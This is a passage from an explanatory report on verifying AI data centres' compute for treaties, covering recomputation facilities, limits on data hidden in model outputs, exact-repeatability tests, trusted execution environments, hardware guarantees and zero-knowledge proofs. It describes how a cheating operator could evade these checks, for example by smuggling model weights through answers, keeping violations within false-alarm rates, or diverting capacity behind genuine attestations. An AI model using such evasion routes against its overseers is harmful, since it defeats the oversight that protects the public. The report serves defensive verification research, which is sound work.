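The closed facility contains at least three separate computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same data, and nothing leaves unless their outputs match. This protects the secrets only if the computers do not share a weakness, so they need different suppliers, hardware and software.

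Rerunning a large model takes powerful AI chips, which are too complicated for either side to trust fully. Each side therefore pairs a fast machine containing these chips with a small, simple computer that it trusts. The simple computer sends the job's inputs to the fast machine, which does the computation and returns its result for comparison with the one the prover recorded. The simple computer withholds the recorded result because a fast machine that had been tampered with could otherwise return it without doing the computation.

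A leak from this facility would be far more serious than a leak of hashes, because the verifier's programmable computers work there on the prover's weights and customer data. Cankaya thinks that leaking even a few bits could matter. The facility might occupy as little as three server racks, so the prover could guard it much more heavily than a whole data centre. Even so, the verifier's computer could be programmed to produce a wrong result, and the resulting disagreement would leak one bit. The draft suggests agreeing on a maximum number of such faults. It does not settle how to install the computers and supply them with power securely.

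### Why the results have to get out

Taps on the outside cables are meant to make hidden work pointless, though they do not stop a prover from running it. The results are of little use if they cannot leave the building. A company that secretly trained a model in a monitored data centre would have to move the weights out to use them elsewhere, and the weights of a large model can take up a terabyte.

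According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic already limits uploads from its servers to slow any theft of its models. But a company that sells access to a model can do little to restrict the model's answers, which may amount to about a terabyte a day. Anyone who controls the servers could try to hide other data in those answers.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* turns this into something a verifier can measure. All traffic from the prover's computers passes through a device that records commitments to it. From time to time the verifier picks an output at random, and the prover has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would predict it well. In the standard measure of information, a token that such a computation predicts with probability *q* has

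−log₂ *q*

bits left unexplained. A token predicted with certainty leaves none, and one predicted with a probability of 50% leaves one bit. If the verifier can predict nothing, a token from a vocabulary of 152,000 can carry about 17 bits.

To keep the data confidential, the prover could recompute the output inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could recompute it inside one that the prover controls. A zero-knowledge proof could replace either arrangement. The proposal includes a plan for a prototype but no results from one.

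In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg's team estimated the unexplained share for real models. On a model with 30 billion parameters, their checks cut the information that someone could hide in its answers to less than 0.5% of the maximum. At that limit, smuggling out the weights of a 1-terabyte model through about a terabyte of output a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

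Cankaya and colleagues applied this result to a much larger data centre and found it less reassuring. Half a percent of 17 bits per token is roughly 0.1 bits. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the unexplained information comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully busy and the cheat controls every answer, but it shows that an unexplained percentage that is safe at a small site may be unsafe at a large one. Partly for this reason, Cankaya and colleagues want recomputation to match exactly.

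The same paper, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a gateway for all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet that could hide a message, releases packets on a fixed schedule and hashes their contents. The prover must store the traffic for as long as the agreement requires. If 100,000 chips sent each token in its own 200-byte wrapper, a year's traffic would fill about 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the price of such a data centre. Sending several tokens together would greatly reduce the storage needed.

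Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues wrote a Python simulation that handled 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at that rate, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of taps to record trading, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. No one has tested whether the gateway would withstand a state's attempts to defeat it, which is the harder question. The design also assumes that the monitored cables are the only way for data to leave, so guards, enclosures and sensors have to close off every other route.

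### Checking how busy the chips were

Some valuable results are very small. A hidden experiment might only test which of two training methods works better, and the answer fits in one bit. Limits on output cannot stop such experiments, so the verifier also needs to know whether the chips had spare time and memory for hidden work.

One approach is to add up the computing that the declared jobs needed and compare the total with what the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues point out that a prover might exaggerate that total, for example by claiming to have run a job more times than it did. They think the hardest case to detect is a declared program that includes useless calculations the prover never carries out.

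Another approach is the memory challenge, a timed test of what a computer holds in its memory. The verifier fills the memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it from unpredictable locations. If the prover has moved some of the data to another machine to make room for hidden work, the reply should take longer. Reading local memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another server adds one or two microseconds. Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would interrupt their work for tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

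Training is harder to monitor than inference. A few hundred chips can answer questions on their own, so the taps need only surround that group. A large training run may occupy the whole data centre and pass huge amounts of data between its chips. The verifier would have to treat the entire building as one unit or tap much faster internal cables, and engineers are still testing whether passive splitters work at those speeds. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking workloads for a property that, it argues, inference has naturally and frontier training cannot have. A verifier could then rule out frontier training while the data centre continued to serve users.

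### Why recomputation may not match

Computers round off numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

AI chips split long sums into parts and work on them simultaneously. Different chips and software versions split the sums differently, which can slightly change the result. A tiny discrepancy can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model selects, and since each token depends on the ones before it, the rest of the answer may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that gave a large model the same prompt 1,000 times, with settings that always select the most likely token, and got 80 different answers.

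The company Thinking Machines Lab found the main cause of this variation (quoted in Willison, 2025). A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how many people are using the service. The batch size affects how the chip divides up its sums. The variation looks random to a user, but someone who knew the size of each batch could reproduce it.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested this with widely used software on Nvidia chips, comparing the numbers inside the model as well as its final answers.

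| What differed between two runs | Were the results identical? |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ten runs on each of seven chip products) | Yes |
| The individual chip, but not the product | Yes |
| The product, with the same arithmetic circuits (H100 and H200) | Yes |
| The arithmetic circuits (A100 and H100) | No |
| The text of other requests in the batch | Yes |
| The number of requests in the batch | Usually not, but yes for some sizes and for many long prompts |
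| The software, after a major update to Nvidia's mathematical library | No, with differences of 1% to 5% |

A prover therefore has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and in the simplest case recording it takes one whole number per step of the computation.

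The one exception Cankaya found was routines that let parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. No practical record would make that order repeatable. He saw this only in some models compressed to low-precision whole numbers. One of these models gave identical results after he switched to a different routine.

### How far exact recomputation has come

A verifier with the right record could repeat the work on the same type of chip. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so the verifier would not need the chip. For one of the two main building blocks of a small language model, the program reproduced every number from four types of chip. For the other, it matched all 71 million numbers from an A100. It also reproduced an A100's results for the whole model, on texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

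The program failed on one step of a 100-token text on an H100, where 38% of the numbers differed because Nvidia's software selected a routine whose workings are secret. The model had only 4 billion parameters. The program does not yet imitate the more complicated structure of most leading models, although repeated runs of several such models on real chips matched each other. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) independently reproduced Nvidia chips' matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, using a method that also covers the multiplications in training.

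Imitating a chip is slow, but the verifier would only do it for a sample. Cankaya estimates that rechecking 3,200 answers a day from a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would keep about 30 processors busy. By the same method, rechecking ten times as many answers with much longer texts would take about 2,750 processors. He calculates that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching a prover that misreports 0.1% of its answers, if the false records are scattered at random. But the 3,200 answers come from 50 batches, so a prover that falsified whole batches would face only 50 independent checks, and the chance of detection would drop to about 5%. The verifier should therefore draw its answers from as many batches as possible.

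Engineers can also write software that gives the same result for any batch size. This simplifies the record but has tended to slow the model down. Cankaya cites an output loss of about 20% for the version by Thinking Machines Lab. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) cites a 61.5% slowdown from the same company and reports an average of 34% for LMSYS's own improved version. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported minimal slowdown for its V4 models.

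But such software also makes undeclared work harder to detect. If the batch size affects the rounding, an exact match is evidence that the prover did not add undeclared work to the batch. With the newer software, the declared answers would be the same with or without undeclared work. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require routines whose rounding depends on whatever the verifier wants to check.

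### Checking without an exact match

When an exact match isn't possible, a verifier can measure how much the results differ. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, using numbers computed from a starting value called a seed. Karvonen and colleagues propose that the prover and the verifier use the same seed. More than 98% of tokens then match, and where they don't, there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

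The verifier scores each token by how strongly its own run favoured a different one. A match scores zero, a near-tie scores slightly above zero, and a token the model would hardly ever have chosen scores high. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. It sets this threshold beforehand by running the method on equipment known to be honest.

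With 300 tokens, this check almost perfectly separated the declared model from a copy with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. Checking an answer is also typically three to five times as fast as generating it, because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once.

The threshold has to allow for every setup that the agreement accepts. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted two types of chip for one model, honest results varied more, and a small change in how randomly the model picked its tokens became harder to detect. An agreement that lets companies use many kinds of equipment will be easier to comply with, but it will also make cheating harder to detect.

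### Would exact repeatability burden everyone?

One critic of the MIRI draft argued that requiring exact repeatability would make monitored computing slow and expensive for honest and dishonest users alike. Every part of the system has to be repeatable at once, including software that only its vendor can change, and any update may break that repeatability. Owners would have to freeze their software or keep retesting it, and the critic expected many to move serious work to unmonitored hardware.

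Cankaya replied that popular inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, so its users would mainly have to keep better records. Developers also have their own reason to want repeatable results, which make training more stable. The critic accepted this argument for inference but not for training.

Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that a verifier might fail to repeat large-scale training or inference even when the prover was honest. That now looks much less of a problem for inference. Cankaya's experiments cover only inference, though, and some common training routines still add numbers in an unpredictable order. Repeatable alternatives exist, and DeepSeek uses them, but no published test shows a verifier reproducing a frontier training run.

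Some of the burden remains even for inference. The verifier needs a working copy of every software version the prover has used, including the prover's private modifications, and the prover has to allow those copies into the closed facility along with the weights. Weekly software updates would create a lot of work for both sides.

### Fault or violation

The MIRI draft distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the prover cannot produce the traffic behind a hash, or produces traffic that does not match it, the prover fails the check. If the traffic matches but recomputation gives a different result, the cause may be a false record, undeclared work or a technical fault, and someone has to investigate. If the computers in the closed facility disagree with each other, only the fact that they disagree leaves the facility, and that also calls for an investigation.

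Accidental faults can be large and last a long time. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that for weeks prevented its models from choosing the most likely token, so that some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. If a verification agreement had been in force, recomputation would have flagged Anthropic even though it had broken no rule. The same checks would also have exposed the bug sooner, so companies might welcome them.

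Rinberg and colleagues' paper gives two different rates for false alarms, below 1% in its summary and 0.01% in its main text. If a verifier checked 10,000 answers a day and these rates applied to each answer, the higher rate could mean up to 100 false alarms a day and the lower rate would mean one. If the lower rate is right and a cheating prover misreports another 0.01% of its answers, the verifier would find two mismatches a day on average instead of one, which nobody would notice in a single day. Over 100 days it would find about 200 instead of 100, far too many to be chance. But the prover could still blame the extra mismatches on a faulty delivery of chips.

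Exact recomputation reduces the number of innocent mismatches, but it doesn't always explain the mismatches that remain. Suppose the record shows a batch of 31 requests, and the result matches only if the verifier assumes 32. The prover may have miscounted, or it may have run one request that it did not declare.

Cankaya wants extensive testing to find out which false alarms are typical, and the first pilots could provide some of that testing. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), the engineering firm Amodo describes a trial system it is building, which uses network taps and the DiFR method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

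The draft does not settle who would judge a mismatch. It proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more, that ends in a finding of error or malice. It treats the content of those steps as partly a political matter. Critics replied that politics cannot solve the whole problem. A cheat could keep its violations within the normal rate of false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore the alarms, and the detector limits how well any procedure can work. The third party's computer could help show which machine was wrong, but not whether anyone meant to deceive.

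In nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's board decides whether a state is in breach. Whoever decides for AI, the first steps after a mismatch should be routine, so that they do not amount to an accusation. The number of false alarms also depends on the rule being checked. Computers can check exactly whether a model is on an approved list. Under the draft's proposal, AI systems would read the records and judge whether someone used an approved model for a forbidden purpose, and their mistakes would add to the false alarms.

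## Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Recomputation requires a guarded facility where the verifier's computers handle the prover's weights and customer data. Two technologies might make that facility unnecessary. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that can sign a statement of what software it is running. Zero-knowledge proofs, the idea behind the warhead test, can show that a computation gave a certain result while keeping chosen inputs secret. Trusted execution environments are already on the market, but the verifier has to trust the chip's maker. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require that trust but take far more computing, though the amount needed fell sharply in 2026.

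### How a chip reports on its own software

A computer loads its software in stages when it starts, from the firmware to the operating system to the application. In a trusted execution environment, the chip's startup process hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a running record, the measurement. If *m* is the measurement so far and *s* is the next piece of software, the new measurement is

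hash(*m*, hash(*s*)).

A change to any piece would change the final code. Software can add to the record but cannot erase it without restarting the environment.

The chip then signs the measurement, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains that the maker fuses a unique secret key into each chip, which certifies the keys that do the signing. The maker also issues certificates for its genuine chips. An outsider can check the signature against the certificate, and the certificate against the maker's public key, without visiting the building. If both are valid and the maker is honest, a genuine chip loaded exactly that software.

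The chip also encrypts what it writes to external memory, so the owner of the building cannot read the data. AI work needs GPUs as well as ordinary processors. Nvidia's H100 GPU has its own key and produces its own attestation. The processor and GPU encrypt the data that passes between them, and a verifier can check both attestations together.

### A yes-or-no answer about a model

Suppose an agreement allows a data centre to run only models on an approved list. The verifier wants to know whether an approved model is running, and the owner does not want to reveal the weights. The check could go like this:

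1. The two sides agree on the source code of a short program that loads a model, hashes its weights and looks for the hash on the approved list. Each side builds the program from the source and works out what its measurement should be.
2. The owner starts the program in a trusted execution environment. The program creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one secret.
3. The verifier sends a random number, so that the owner cannot reuse an old attestation.
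4. The owner encrypts the weights with the public key and loads them. Only the program can decrypt them.
5. The program hashes the weights and finds the hash on the list. The chip signs a statement that contains the measurement, the random number and the word "yes".
6. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate, the measurement and the random number.

The verifier learns only the answer. If the list contains several models, the verifier does not even learn which one is running.

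*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a working version of a more ambitious check, a safety test of a model. The model's owner encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the questions and the scoring program. The environment runs the test and signs a single score, together with hashes of the model and the test. The owner never sees the questions, so it cannot train the model to pass them, and the auditor never sees the weights. The environment can also sign the model's later answers to users, which ties those answers to the tested model.

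The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 compressed to 4 bits per parameter. It answered 500 questions from each of three tests. On a test of general knowledge it scored 51.4%, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Amazon's environment could not use a GPU, so the prototype produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the environment and $0.12 on the GPU, or about 48 times as much. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, but that matches the figure for an ordinary processor without the protection. Most of the gap came from the lack of a GPU, since the protection itself only about doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected computing.

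Companies have gone further with commercial products. Gloria Z describes systems from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil that answer users' questions in trusted execution environments, so users can check that the company cannot read their messages. In December 2024, EQTY Lab (2024) announced a product that issues signed certificates for training, inference and tests, and said its first clients were already receiving it. These products show that customers will pay for attestation, but they are weaker evidence that it would withstand attack by a state. Lucid Computing's test site, where a team tries to defeat the checks, could provide some evidence of whether it would.

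According to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), current versions are also generally impractical for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

### What an attestation leaves out

The measurement covers the software the chip loaded, which may not be everything that affects its behaviour. The security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design and, as Gloria Z reports, heavily emphasised gaps in what the measurement covered. A setting that the chip reads but does not measure could change what the program does without changing the attestation.

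The owner can also run other programs alongside the approved one. A server can host several isolated environments at once, and an attestation from one contains no information about the others. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, whose owner diverts 1% of the capacity. That 1% would reach 10²⁴ operations, the lowest of the treaty limits discussed earlier, in about 116 days, and every attestation the verifier received during that time could be genuine.

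A verifier could demand attestations from every chip and compare them with power use, network traffic and the declared work. Gloria Z considers this accounting one of the hardest problems, with no settled design even for a data centre at a known location.

### Why rivals may refuse to trust the maker

Anyone who has a chip's secret key, or can persuade the maker to certify a new key, can sign an attestation for software that never ran, even without a chip. Buyers also cannot see how the maker designed the chip, manufactured it or stored its keys. Gloria Z names AMD, Intel and Nvidia, all American companies, as holders of the top-level keys.

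If the United States and China used these chips to check each other, they would have different worries. China would have to trust that the US government had never obtained a false certificate from an American company, and it might suspect that the chips were sending its secrets to Washington. The United States would have less reason to doubt the certificates, but the chips it was checking would be in Chinese buildings, where their owner could take them apart. Physical attacks have already broken some commercial versions of these chips.

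Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same check on chips from several makers, so that each party can rely on an attestation it trusts. This makes it harder to get a false result accepted, but it puts the weights at greater risk, because every environment has to receive them and one insecure chip is enough to leak them. The three computers in the MIRI design share this problem, though guards surround them.

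Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a three-part report on guarantees built into hardware, think that today's limited security may be enough for domestic regulation. A company would find it hard to hide a major effort to defeat the chips' security, and a regulator could also question its staff and take it to court. Today's security may also be enough among allies that already trust the same chipmakers with their own secrets. Between rivals, Petrie and Aarne would use trusted execution environments as a stopgap, backed by seals, sensors and intelligence services, while engineers develop hardware that both sides can examine.

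### A separate processor to enforce the rules

Petrie and Aarne propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which adds a small guarantee processor beside the AI chip. This processor monitors the chip's work, checks it against the agreed rules and signs a certificate if the work complies. In the most secure version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip goes through the guarantee processor, so nobody has to trust the AI chip's own reports. One rule could be a limit on training computation, with the guarantee processors on many chips jointly counting the operations in a run.

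A guarantee processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, so its designers could publish the whole design without giving away trade secrets. Inspectors could then compare the design with scans of randomly chosen processors. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and act on a result that at least two agree on. Neither option fully solves the problem of finding flaws planted during manufacture.

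A secure enclosure protects the hardware from tampering. To verify past work, the enclosure only needs to show afterwards that someone has opened it. Verifying a promise about future work requires more, because a state that no longer cares about being caught could open the enclosure and remove the processor. For that case, Petrie and Aarne propose an enclosure that permanently disables the AI chip when it detects tampering. IBM and Private Machines already sell small security devices with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard, and nobody has publicly broken the current ones. AI chips are larger and give off a lot of heat, so their enclosures would need a different design.

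The rules can change after installation, but only if enough of the parties named beforehand sign the update. This would let the parties tighten an agreement's rules without new chips, as Baker's second preparation requires. But a majority that could approve updates alone could impose limits on the other parties' chips, and if every party had a veto, any one of them could block the repair of a security flaw. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring approval from different parties for different kinds of update, which would let routine repairs pass more easily than new limits.

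### How soon flexHEG could be ready

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described a flexHEG prototype that measured power use in detail, only one of the full design's functions. That August, Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, proposed a three-year programme costing about $30 million to build a mature prototype and demonstrate it in realistic conditions. Industry would then develop it for mass production. They argue that companies are unlikely to build the technology fast enough on their own, because none has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. They also emphasise domestic and trade uses. For example, a government could let companies export chips more widely if the chips themselves enforced limits on where and how customers used them.

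New chips also take time to replace old ones. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding the hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development. The changeover would therefore be complete 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start serious work. If they started in December 2026, that would be between August 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had wanted the hardware ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build before 2030.

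Equipment that owners can add to existing servers would arrive sooner. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, which handles traffic between a server and the rest of the data centre. Some operators already buy this card from a different maker than the AI chip. A cheating owner could disconnect an add-on more easily, so it would need its own enclosure. Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase of 1% to 2% would ordinarily be a significant burden, but that companies might accept 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% if leaders strongly backed the scheme.

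### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier rely on mathematics instead of the chip. The owner publishes a commitment to the model's weights. It can then prove that the model with those weights produced a given answer to a given prompt, without revealing the weights. Anyone can check the proof, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the checking time at milliseconds to seconds for typical systems.

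Using a zero-knowledge proof usually makes the model's architecture public, including the number of layers and their sizes, because the architecture determines the equations that the proof has to satisfy. This would reveal valuable information about a company whose advantage lies partly in its architecture. Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations*, are working on proofs that hide the architecture too.

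Many of these proofs use a method called sumcheck, which lets the verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose the prover has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims they add up to 17.

1. The prover sends the sum of the first pair, 8, and the sum of the second pair, 9. The verifier confirms that 8 + 9 = 17.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 4, which combines the two pairs into one. The new pair is 3 + 4 × (2 − 3) = −1 and 5 + 4 × (7 − 5) = 13. It should add up to 8 + 4 × (9 − 8) = 12.
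3. The prover sends −1 and 13, and the verifier confirms that they add up to 12.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 2, which combines the pair into a single number, −1 + 2 × (13 + 1) = 27.
5. The prover uses the commitment to show that the original four numbers, combined in this way, really give 27.

Now suppose the prover claims a total of 18. It has to send two sums that add up to 18, such as 9 and 9. The random number 4 turns these into 9 + 4 × (9 − 9) = 9, but the true pair adds up to 12, so the prover has to lie again. Its final number then does not match its commitment. The prover can escape detection only if the verifier picks an unlucky number, such as 1 in the first round. This is unlikely in real systems, which choose from billions of numbers or more. Each round halves the list, so a list of a billion numbers takes only 30 rounds.

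Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, which also consists of long sums, and a more elaborate version of sumcheck can check it. For other operations, the proof shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table agreed beforehand. The prover can keep the intermediate numbers secret by masking them with random ones, much as the preloaded counts hid the image in the warhead test.

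The verifier does little work, but the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the computation. The prover also has to use exact arithmetic on large whole numbers, whereas AI chips get their speed from approximate arithmetic on low-precision numbers.

### A budget of proofs

A data centre cannot practically prove every answer, but proving a random sample may be enough. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls zero-knowledge proofs its "plan B", which would replace the closed facility if the proofs become practical. The taps would still record hashes of the traffic so that the prover could not choose which answers to prove.

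The draft works out a budget from zkLLM, a system from 2024 that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one GPU can produce about 108 proofs a day, and 100 GPUs can produce about 10,800. If all of them are valid, the 3/*n* rule gives

3 / 10,800 ≈ 0.028%.

The verifier can then be 95% confident that no more than about 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rule. In the draft's example, the proofs occupy only 0.05% of the data centre's 200,000 GPUs.

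But the same example has 17 billion requests a day, and 0.028% of that is nearly 5 million. Whether this matters depends on the rule. An owner who secretly replaced the approved model for 5 million ordinary requests would gain little. If the rule forbids using a model to design weapons, 5 million requests could be more than enough. After a month of checks that find no cheating, the bound falls to about 160,000 requests a day, if the cheating is spread evenly. An owner who cheats on only one day would be no more likely to be caught than after a single day of checks.

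Proofs take longer to generate for larger models. The draft assumes that a model 100 times larger needs only ten times as much proving time, based on how zkLLM's proving time grew across much smaller models. If proving time instead grew in proportion to the model's size, 100 GPUs would produce only about 108 proofs a day, and the bound would rise to 2.8%.

### Faster provers in 2026

Newer systems are much faster. According to a researcher's announcement, *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the time to prove one token from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fell from 3,600 seconds to 1.5 seconds in three years. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, works on a version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026)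 reports a speed of about 110 tokens a second on one H100. According to Anthropic, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

| System | Parameters in the model | Tokens proved per second on one GPU | Hides the weights | Size of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
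| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2.6 | Yes | Under 0.2 MB |
| Sable | 32 billion | 44 | No | 141 MB |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 | Yes | 5 to 8 MB |
| FlashProve | 400 billion (17 billion per token) | 110 | Yes | 19 MB |

The systems ran on different GPUs with texts of different lengths, so the speeds are only roughly comparable. CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* reports that Attestable, an Israeli start-up, has raised $20 million and wants to serve both companies and governments. Attestable has not published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company calls its measurements alpha results.

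At FlashProve's speed, a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 9.3 seconds to prove, so 100 GPUs could prove roughly 930,000 such requests a day. If a day of proofs revealed no violations, that would bound violations at about 0.0003% of requests, or 55,000 of the 17 billion, instead of nearly 5 million. This assumes that each request fits within FlashProve's current limit of 1,024 tokens, but many real conversations are much longer.

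Each proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with ordinary software. That is tolerable for a sample of requests but too much for every request. The owner also needs about 39 minutes to prepare a commitment to the model, which then lasts for some 16 million requests.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a complete reply, including the random choice of tokens and the point where the reply stops, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. But the proof reveals some values from inside the computation. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

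All the fast systems in the table prove whole-number arithmetic, but most companies run their models with rounded decimals. When Anthropic's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version of the same model, none matched that version's preferred token at every position, according to Ticong in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. A strict check would therefore have failed an honest provider every time. FlashProve also offers a looser check, which gives weaker assurance.

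Alternatively, the company could serve the whole-number version to its users. Solberg's tests suggest the loss in quality would be tolerable. Two of the converted models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, though another model's most likely token differed from the original's in about 14% of positions. The company would have to accept that loss, and any slowdown, on all its traffic so that the verifier could check a few answers.

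The software could also have bugs. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that their protocol accepts only true statements and keeps the weights secret. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, and the fast verifier agreed with it in every test. The program that generates the proofs has no such guarantee. A bug in it could not make a false statement pass a correct verifier, but it could leak secrets, so the owner has to examine that program. Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to generate a proof might reveal something about the weights.

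FlashProve is meant for customers, who already know the prompt and the answer. Under a treaty, a foreign inspector should not see either, so the proof would also have to hide them and show that they match the hashes from the network taps. Proving the hashes may take little time. Solberg reports that part of the work of proving a hash takes 2.8 microseconds for each 64-byte step. At 200 bytes of traffic per token, that part would take about 9 milliseconds for 1,024 tokens. Nobody has yet combined such a proof with a working tap.

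*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much lighter method, which commits to all the values in a computation in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals only a few of them for checking. zkLLM took 388 seconds on the same model. The lighter method assumes that different models produce recognisably different internal values. Each check also reveals some of the weights, so repeated checks would gradually expose a secret model.

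### Proofs of training

To prove training, the prover must show that it calculated each change to the weights correctly. *VeriLoRA* (2025) was the first system to do this for large language models. It covers a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. According to figures collected by Xia and colleagues, each step takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours on one GPU. A later system reduced the proving time to between 17 and 31 seconds a step, using two to four GPUs.

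Training a frontier model from scratch changes all the weights and takes many more steps, on thousands of chips. None of the systems that Xia and colleagues review has been used to prove a training run of that kind. Sampling could also help here. An older system, VeriML, had the prover commit to the model's state throughout training and then prove randomly chosen steps, though only for much simpler models.

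*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids most of the computation by proving only the outcome of training. The owner commits to a finished model and proves that it reaches a claimed score on examples chosen by an auditor. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long the training took, and the proof takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. It would help a customer who paid for a model of a certain quality, but it would do little for a treaty that limits training, because it does not show how much computation the owner used or which data the model was trained on.

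### Trust, leaks and cost compared

At a declared data centre, these methods differ mainly in whom each side has to trust.

| Method | Verifier must trust | Prover must trust | What the verifier may learn | Readiness in late 2026 | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | The chip's maker, its keys and its resistance to tampering | The chip's maker and the agreed program | The agreed answer; possibly more from timing and memory use | On sale; not yet practical for the largest models | About 48 times the cost of a GPU in one prototype without GPUs; perhaps 5 times with them |
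| flexHEG | The guarantee processor and its enclosure | The guarantee processor and the parties that approve updates | A signed certificate of compliance | Partial prototype in 2025; 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips | Unknown; designers aim to add little to the cost of a data centre |
| Network taps and recomputation | Its own computers, the shared optical parts and the guards | Its own computers, the shared optical parts and the guards | Hashes, and one bit whenever the computers disagree | Parts tested; nobody has built the whole system | Target below 10% of the hardware's price, ideally below 1% |
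| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | The mathematics and its own checking program; the taps, if it samples traffic | The mathematics and its own proving program | The architecture, and in current systems the prompt and answer; possibly more from timing | Research prototypes, up to 1,024 tokens for the largest model | 70 to 95 times the GPU time for each answer proved |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The mathematics and its own checking program | The mathematics and its own proving program | Usually the architecture | Fine-tuning of models up to 13 billion parameters | About 1,000 times the computing for each step in VeriLoRA |

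## Experiments that infer a chip's work from its power supply

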